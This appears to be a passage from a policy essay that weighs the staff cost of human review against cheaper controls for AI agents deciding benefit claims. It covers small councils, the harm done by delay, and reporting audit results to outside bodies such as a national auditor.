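An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official may well be right if this means having a person read every file, since an authority with 6,000 claims a day would need 200 reviewers.

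But the measures differ greatly in cost. A spending cap, a restricted login or a log costs little per claim once built, while human review takes staff time. Checking 150 files at 12 minutes each takes 30 hours, or a day's work for five officials. If officials also considered the 600 most difficult claims, the authority would need another 20. It would then have 25 people on review instead of 200, plus the staff who test and maintain the agent. Under Canada's guidance, departments should plan for these staff and allow for reviewers' fatigue, which seems a minimum. A department that cannot pay for 25 reviewers should probably let its agent make fewer decisions.

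These costs are hardest on small authorities. A council with 40 claims a week can't keep a testing team. Several councils could share an agent and a team to oversee it, but a fault in the agent would then affect tenants in all of them.

Delay can also do harm, sometimes to the department and sometimes to the tenant. If a department waits 28 days before it enforces a £2,000 repayment order, it loses about £8 in interest at 5% a year, which is clearly worth it to give the tenant time to find her payslips. But a tenant who faces eviction next week may lose her home if an official takes 28 days to consider her request for the hardship supplement. The department could let the agent make a small provisional payment at once and leave the final decision to the official. Some of that money would go to people who turn out not to qualify, but an unnecessary payment of £200 does much less harm than an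 eviction.

Oversight can also save money if it stops a scheme like Robodebt early. However, several officials already knew about Robodebt's averaging, so another internal check might have changed nothing. The results of an authority's checks should therefore go to someone outside the department with no reason to keep them quiet, such as the national auditor or a parliamentary committee.
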